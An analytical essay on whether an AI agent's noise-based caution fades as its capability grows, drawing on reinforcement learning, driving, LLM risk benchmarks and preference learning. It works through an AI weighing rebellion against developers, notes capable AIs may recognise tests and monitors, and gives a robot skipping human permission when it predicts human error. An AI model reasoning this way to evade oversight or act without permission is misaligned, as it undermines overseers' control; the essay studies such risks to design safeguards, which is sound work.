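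Across 33 trained agents, the share of contradicted trade-offs was almost unrelated to the game score. In Breakout, further training raised the average score from 8.6 to 14.4, but the share stayed between 81% and 88%. An agent like this could improve at its task without losing its spurious caution, so we can't assume that greater capability always lowers the noise an agent acts on.

Conversely, estimates of ignorance can shrink without any new knowledge. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained networks of different widths to recognise handwritten digits. Wider networks disagreed less with one another on both familiar and unfamiliar images, though their accuracy was about the same. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like an average of many smaller predictors. If each network averaged ten independent predictors, the variance of the means in the gamble example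 would appear to be 0.3 instead of 3, and the ambiguity penalty would be 0.95 instead of 5.

Disagreement among the wider networks was still slightly better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. A system that asks for help on its most uncertain cases might therefore work as well as before. But a system that asks for help whenever disagreement exceeds a fixed level would ask less often as its networks grew, even if it had learned nothing more.

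### Experiments with better views and larger models

Driving experiments come closest to showing how richer observation changes caution. In *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024), a simulated car must turn left across two lanes while a stopped vehicle blocks its view. If it allows for hidden traffic, it waits until the view clears, but with information about the whole scene it can determine in advance that crossing is safe. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) shows the change within a single drive. The car slows because parked trucks hide part of the oncoming lane, then accelerates fully once it can see that the approaching vehicle poses no threat.

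A car can also get this information indirectly. In *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (2019), the car treats a neighbouring driver's behaviour as evidence about pedestrians it can't see. When the neighbour doesn't slow down, the car keeps its speed, whereas a planner that always assumes a hidden pedestrian slows down anyway.

Better observation had the opposite effect in the *CooperDrive* road tests (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where vehicles shared information about the objects they detected. At intersections with blocked views, sharing made the cars react earlier and stop with larger margins. As in the variance example, less uncertainty made the cars bolder when the road was clear and more careful when it wasn't. But these planners guard against hidden vehicles and pedestrians that may already be there, and none of the experiments tested whether a learned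 noise penalty fell.

Evidence from larger models is less direct. Reinforcement learning systems often use the lower of two value estimates, because networks tend to overestimate how good an action is. In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) gave their agents a strongly regularised value network about seven times the usual size. On simulated control tasks, these agents did better with the average of the two estimates than with the lower one. Nauman and colleagues credit the regularisation, which prevented overestimation without the pessimism of using the lower estimate. Their optimistic techniques, including averaging, helped smaller networks most, so the result doesn't show that size makes an agent less cautious. The pessimism also guarded against estimation error rather than chance, and the designers, not the agents, removed it.

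*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that OpenAI's models gambled more with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Their loss aversion, the extra weight they put on losses compared with gains, also fell, while their risk aversion did not change significantly. These results only partly match the predicted pattern of bolder behaviour with an unchanged attitude to risk, because the fall in loss aversion is itself a change of attitude. The study also doesn't show that the newer models faced less noise.

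More recent models don't show a simple trend towards boldness. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered six models gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. The four frontier models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose, while the two smaller open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral. GPT 5.6 Sol, for example, was risk-neutral at $10 but discounted the largest gambles by about 8%. A test with small stakes would therefore underestimate its caution with large ones.

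A model's caution may also respond only weakly to the amount of risk. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), people raised their bets as the odds improved, but language models adjusted theirs less. DeepSeek's model bet around 90% whatever the odds. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer response in a betting game, where models generally took less risk as the cost of taking part rose, though by very different amounts. Lower noise would do little to change the bets of an agent that hardly responds to the odds.

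No published experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence, in which an agent with a fixed attitude to risk becomes more capable, finds structure in what it had treated as noise, and then acts less cautiously. Behaviour alone couldn't establish it, because a model that perceives less risk may make the same choices as one that is less averse to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates these explanations by measuring how much risk a model perceives and how strongly it responds to that perception. Applying both measurements to weaker and stronger models in the same situations would show whether falling noise explains any loss of caution.

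## The argument that caution based on noise fades with capability

A designer who relies on noise to keep an agent cautious may lose that safeguard as the agent becomes more capable. The argument has five premises:

1. The agent's caution depends on its own estimate of noise.
2. That estimate is relative to what the agent can observe, represent, compute and collect.
3. Greater capability extends these.
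4. The noise that remains for every agent is too small, or too far from the decisions that matter, to sustain the caution.
5. Nothing else in the agent's design replaces it.

No one appears to have published the whole argument, which combines results from separate fields. The closest published point is Forethought's concession that risk aversion would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain a rebellion would succeed. Forethought is referring to extremely powerful AIs, but good forecasting could also make an AI that certain.

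Suppose an AI meets many opportunities to rebel, half of which would succeed, and is 99% sure that its developers will pay it for cooperating. In Forethought's main example, the utility of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), so no amount of wealth is worth more than 1. An AI that can't tell the opportunities apart values rebellion at 0.5 and a promised $394 at 0.97, so it always cooperates. A better forecaster with the same risk aversion might give half of the opportunities a 99.9% chance of success and the other half a 0.1% chance, which leaves the average at 50%. It would rebel whenever it met one of the first kind, because no promised payment could be worth more than 0.99.

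### Caution that doesn't come from noise

Caution depends on noise in some agents but not in others. *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (2026) describes simulated agents that gather food while avoiding predators. When their perception is fairly reliable, maximising food works well. Above a noise level of about 0.2 to 0.3, survival depends mainly on avoiding rare, catastrophic mistakes, and the agents' behaviour changes accordingly. If an agent's perception improved enough to bring noise back below that level, its behaviour would presumably change back.

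Language models have become less cautious without any change in noise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* offered successive OpenAI models a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which is worth 10 on average. GPT-4.1's choices valued the gamble at a sure 7.57 tokens, and GPT-5.1's valued it at 9.29. GPT-5.6 was almost risk-neutral. The prompt stated the odds, so every model faced the same noise. The paper attributes the change to newer models being more likely to calculate the expected value and follow it.

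The trend has exceptions. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other leading models, and Opus 5.5 was even more so and often refused to choose. The paper concludes that scaling does not inevitably produce risk neutrality. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* similarly found that models with comparable scores on standard benchmarks had systematically different attitudes to risk.

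The premise therefore holds for an agent with an explicit penalty for variance, but it is doubtful for current language models, whose caution seems to depend more on their training. A developer who tests only whether a model's forecasts have improved could miss a loss of caution unrelated to forecasting.

### Uneven gains in capability

The best-supported part of the argument is that noise is relative to an agent's resources. But an agent acts on its estimate of the noise, which can stay wrong as the agent grows more capable. Prasad's game-playing agents kept estimating risk where there was none, even as their scores improved.

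If capability means the range of variables, rules, computation and data available to an agent, greater capability extends these by definition, but a real upgrade may extend only one of them. A larger network with the same camera can't remove the noise that remains when identical images are followed by different outcomes. Caution may therefore stay level through several upgrades and then drop suddenly, as when a predictor that has seen nine of ten relevant bits sees the tenth. Stable caution in past models is therefore weak evidence of how cautious the next one will be.

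### Noise that moves to new tasks

Quantum noise mostly averages out in large objects, and chaos mainly limits distant forecasts. An agent that kept making the same everyday decisions might therefore eventually face little noise, but capable agents probably won't keep making the same decisions.

Suppose the variance of a project's outcome grows by 1 for every month the project runs, and an agent accepts projects with a variance of up to 4. The agent will plan up to four months ahead. If better forecasting halves the monthly variance, it can plan up to eight months ahead. Its longest projects will still have a variance of 4, so they will carry as large a penalty for variance as before.

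This preserves a kind of caution, but perhaps not the kind a designer needs. The agent still hesitates at the limit of what it can predict, but that limit is now further out. A four-month project that it would once have barely accepted now has a variance of only 2. If the designer was counting on noise to discourage a particular action, the agent's caution about more ambitious ones doesn't help.

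An agent's own reasoning may also become a source of noise. Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme in 2025 split the errors of reasoning models into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which differs between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the errors as tasks got harder and reasoning got longer. An agent that recognised this would have a reason to be careful with hard tasks. But a larger share of variance doesn't imply that a more capable model is less consistent on a given task.

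Opponents who deliberately randomise are another lasting source of noise. This noise can directly affect important decisions, but it exists only if someone introduces it.

People may also remain partly unpredictable without trying. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.27 million trials in which 1,392 people chose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. People choose more erratically when they have six choices left than when they have one, and this variation gives them a chance to find the better machine. A simple model fitted to each person predicted their first free choice 79.9% of the time when it was their only one and 73.7% of the time when five more would follow. Neural networks given each player's identity raised these figures to 81.9% and 75.9%, but the gap between them barely changed.

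Luo and colleagues conclude that the extra variability is substantially random. Their evidence shows that richer models alone don't remove it. The networks' only input was the record of the games, so some of the variability could depend on things not recorded, such as a player's attention.

### Other reasons for caution

An agent that no longer has noise as a reason for caution may have other reasons to behave well. Forethought presents risk aversion as one of several defences, along with control measures and training AIs to be helpful, harmless and honest, so the argument shows at most that one of these defences would fail.

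But the replacement shouldn't depend on the same kind of uncertainty. Forethought expects less powerful AIs to hesitate partly because an apparent opportunity to take over might be a test, or because monitors might be watching. A more capable AI may be better at recognising tests and finding out what the monitors can see. These doubts could fade along with its doubts about whether the rebellion would work.

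*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* gives some reason not to assume that other restraints will work. Many leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, largely ignored details such as legal or moral constraints and treated each scenario as a calculation about amounts and odds. Claude Opus 5 was more sensitive to context. The paper warns that choices between gambles may not predict what a model does as an agent.

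### When caution ought to fade

A driver who can see that the road is clear has no reason to drive slowly, and an agent that can foresee an outcome actually faces less risk. On this view, learning is supposed to reduce caution, and a designer who prevented that would only make the agent worse at its job.

This is right if the agent's confidence is accurate, but an agent can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of failing and an agent comes to believe the chance is 1%. The entropy of its forecast falls from 0.722 to 0.081 bits, while its average surprise at what happens rises to 1.34 bits. The grounding measure of Alamri and colleagues would reveal the error, but calculating that measure requires more than the model's predictions.

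Overseers can check an agent's confidence against outcomes, but this is slow for rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, an overseer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the overseer can't safely run those trials.

An agent can also predict an outcome accurately without that outcome being good. Risk aversion can protect an agent's owner from bad luck, which matters less as luck plays a smaller part. It can also protect people from an agent with the wrong goals, because an agent that fears failure may not attempt something drastic. Better forecasting makes this second protection more necessary, as in the rebellion example, where the danger came from the forecaster being right about which rebellions would succeed.

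### Human error as noise

An agent that learns its goals from people has to decide which of their choices were mistakes. Most methods of preference learning assume that people tend to choose what is better for them but sometimes err at random. In the standard model, known as Boltzmann rationality, someone who values options a and b at u(a) and u(b) chooses a with probability

e^(βu(a)) / (e^(βu(a)) + e^(βu(b)))

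*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that β ranges from zero, where choices are random, to infinity, where the person always chooses the best option. When β = 1 and two options differ in value by 2, the person picks the worse one 12% of the time. The model has no variable that could predict when this will happen, so human error is aleatoric by assumption.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute much of this apparent noise to hidden context, which affects people's choices but which the learner doesn't receive. In their example, a college admissions chatbot asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and prefer other content by 1 unit, while the other 20% prefer the Pell Grant information by 10 units. Showing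 the information would be better by 1.2 units on average. With β = 1, however, the standard model infers from the 80–20 split that other content is better by 1.39 units, as if the 20% had chosen by mistake.

Chess shows how much real human error a finer model can predict, because online games record every move and the time left on each clock. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, a network that predicts the moves people play. Its training data leaves out moves made under time pressure, because they tend to be noisier. Other researchers have since treated the clock as information:

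- Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, raised the accuracy of a move predictor by 5.24 percentage points by giving it the last 20 moves, and by a further 2.38 points by adding the clock. The final accuracy was 55.2%.
- Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical networks, one of which received the clock. When players had less than 5% of their time left, that network predicted 59.1% of moves and the other 56.6%.

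Dziwniel and Lu also compared how often people and networks blundered in the same time-trouble positions. People blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network with the clock on 11.4%, and the one without it on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the network with the clock the same positions but plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0%. Matching the blunder rate is easier than predicting each blunder, and even the better network failed to predict about 40% of moves in time trouble. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) found that fitting a model to one player also improved predictions of that player's moves, including major blunders, over those of a general model.

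If an agent can predict when people will err, it may stop deferring to them. Suppose a robot thinks a plan has an 80% chance of being good, worth +1, and a 20% chance of being bad, worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.6 on average. Asking a human who misjudges 10% of plans is worth 0.7, so the robot always asks. It then discovers that the human makes mistakes only when rushed, which is a quarter of the time, and that the error rate in those cases is 40%. Asking a rushed human is worth only 0.4, so the robot now acts without permission when the human is rushed.

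If the robot's figures are right, this raises the average outcome from 0.7 to 0.75. But to learn what counts as good from human choices, the robot had to assume which of those choices were mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which choices are mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), which gives the person's action in each situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

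Suppose a chess player gives away a queen when short of time. The obvious explanation is that the player wants to win and made a mistake. Another is that the player wants to make exactly the moves they make, and never errs. A third is that the player wants to avoid those moves and always does the opposite of what they want. All three explanations predict the same move in every position, so observing more games can't distinguish them. A learner that treated predictable behaviour as a sign of preference might conclude that people want to lose their queens when short of time.

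Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, and the two strange explanations are among the simplest available because they need little more than a description of the policy. Reversing the signs of both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that a sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.

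But people recognise one another's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives this hope some support. It identifies mild assumptions about human behaviour under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human, so refining the model steadily helps.

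Keeping the crude model isn't a safe alternative. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that inference suffered far more from wrongly assuming Boltzmann errors than from differences between kinds of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small reward because they can't see a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, this would be evidence that they prefer the small one. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) allows for systematic mistakes and predicted people's behaviour better in its experiments, but it leaves to future work whether this improves the inferred rewards.

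The noise from human error can therefore fall a long way without the agent learning what the person wants, which is what it most needs to know. Even if the agent predicted every choice the person made, and so had no noise left to make it hesitate, it could still be wrong about what the person wants.

### Ways to keep an agent cautious

Designers could try to make caution independent of what the agent can predict. To compare the drawbacks, we can again use the gamble with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 4, and an agent whose new feature explains three quarters of the variance. The average gain below includes every gamble offered, with refusals counted as zero.

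| Rule | Gambles accepted | Average gain | Variance of an accepted gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty based on the agent's own noise estimate | 72% | 1.66 | 1 |
| Penalty fixed at a reference model's estimate | 39% | 1.24 | 1 |
| Real noise added to restore the old variance | 39% | 1.24 | 4 |
| No variance penalty, but 5% weight on a loss of 20 | 60% | 1.57 | 1 |
| A ban on this kind of gamble | 0% | 0 | – |

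#### A reference noise level

The designer can freeze an older model and use its noise estimate of 4 in the penalty, while the agent uses its own forecast of the mean. The agent then needs a mean above 2, as before the upgrade. This reduces the average gain by a quarter.

The safeguard inherits the reference model's blind spots. The model may assign near certainty to a case that is really close to a coin toss, like the $10 million apartment whose location it isn't given. Using the larger of the two noise estimates would help when the agent's estimate is more accurate. But an agent that searches through many plans may still find dangerous ones that look safe under both estimates.

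Siththaranjan and colleagues tested something similar on chatbots. Their reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, learned from ratings of helpfulness and ratings of harmlessness that weren't labelled as one or the other. For each answer it estimated a range of possible scores. The range is wide where the two aims conflict, and many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, exploit that conflict. Penalising a wide range made the reward model much less likely to give jailbroken answers the higher score.

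A more capable chatbot would not narrow that range, because the range comes from a separate reward model. Telling the reward model which aim each rater had would narrow the range and remove this protection, although the two aims would still conflict.

#### Added noise

A designer can make outcomes truly unpredictable, for example with a quantum device. In the table, this costs as much as the reference level and makes people's results more variable. Its advantage is that the agent can't remove the unpredictability by learning.

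Random checks use such noise more efficiently. In the rebellion example, suppose overseers check a few randomly chosen occasions, and a check always stops a rebellion and leaves the AI with nothing. If the chance of a check exceeds about 3%, the AI prefers the promised $394 to rebelling, even if every unchecked rebellion would succeed. Better forecasting doesn't change this unless the AI can learn in advance which occasions will be checked. The checks would not deter an AI that could defeat them.

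#### Raising the agent's risk aversion

If the variance falls to a quarter, quadrupling the agent's risk aversion keeps the penalty the same. But the designer has to keep raising the risk aversion as the noise falls, and if the noise fell to zero, no level of risk aversion would work.

Too much risk aversion is also dangerous. Forethought considers an AI that can earn $394 with 51% probability by cooperating or steal $10 with 99% probability. The AI cooperates with its usual risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, but with a coefficient of 1 it would steal, because it would value $10 almost as much as any larger sum.

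#### Probabilities that learning doesn't narrow

A designer can stop an agent's range of plausible probabilities from narrowing completely by always reserving some weight, ε, for the worst outcome:

value = (1 − ε) × expected outcome + ε × worst outcome

With ε = 5% and a worst outcome of −20, the agent accepts a gamble only if its mean is above 1.05. That threshold stays the same however well the agent can predict the result. In the table, an agent following this rule gains 7% less than a risk-neutral agent would.

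The rule works only if the agent has a safe option that is exempt from it. If refusing could also lead to a loss of 20, both options would carry the same 5% penalty, and the agent would choose the one with the better average. Someone also has to decide how bad the worst outcome is, and an agent with mistaken goals may not regard the designer's worst outcome as bad.

#### Hard constraints

A ban on an action doesn't depend on noise, so it applies however confident the agent becomes. But it also rules out the cases in which the action would have been beneficial. A rule that limits probabilities, such as "never act if the chance of killing someone exceeds one in a million", is weaker because it depends on the agent's own estimate.

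The main difficulty is knowing what to ban. Cohen and Hutter (2020) observe in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that nobody can list every bad outcome in a sufficiently complex environment. A more capable agent can also find more ways to reach a bad outcome without taking any banned action.

#### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter design an agent that avoids bad events its designers never thought of. The agent weights many possible models of the world and updates the weights as it learns. It keeps the most probable models that together hold a share β of the total weight, such as 95%, and chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. It can also defer to a mentor, who may be human, and is more likely to do so when the mentor seems able to earn much more reward than it would.

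Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, the agent's set of models includes one that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, this model predicts as well as the true model, so no evidence counts against it. If β is high enough, the agent always takes this model into account, and so leaves it to the mentor to cause the event for the first time.

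The probability that the agent breaks this rule for a given event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial weight of the true model and c is the weight of the model with the disaster, relative to the true one. Suppose w is 1% and c is one in a thousand. To keep the probability below 1%, the agent may ignore only one ten-millionth of the total weight. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could make w much larger. A designer who gave the agent strong prior knowledge that new events are usually harmless would lower c, and the agent would then need a higher β for the same protection.

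This caution comes from ignorance rather than noise. Unlike ordinary ignorance, it doesn't fade, because the agent can refute the model that predicts disaster only by causing the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent still eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and in one of their examples it does better.

The method has large drawbacks. It is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and the performance guarantee sets no limit on how long the agent will take to match the mentor. The safety guarantee applies to good and bad events alike, so the agent would also leave the first trial of a valuable new treatment to the mentor. It doesn't protect against harm that has already occurred once, or against a disaster that the mentor causes. The probability that the agent asks the mentor falls towards zero as it learns, so a designer who wanted it to keep consulting people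 would need another way to ensure that.
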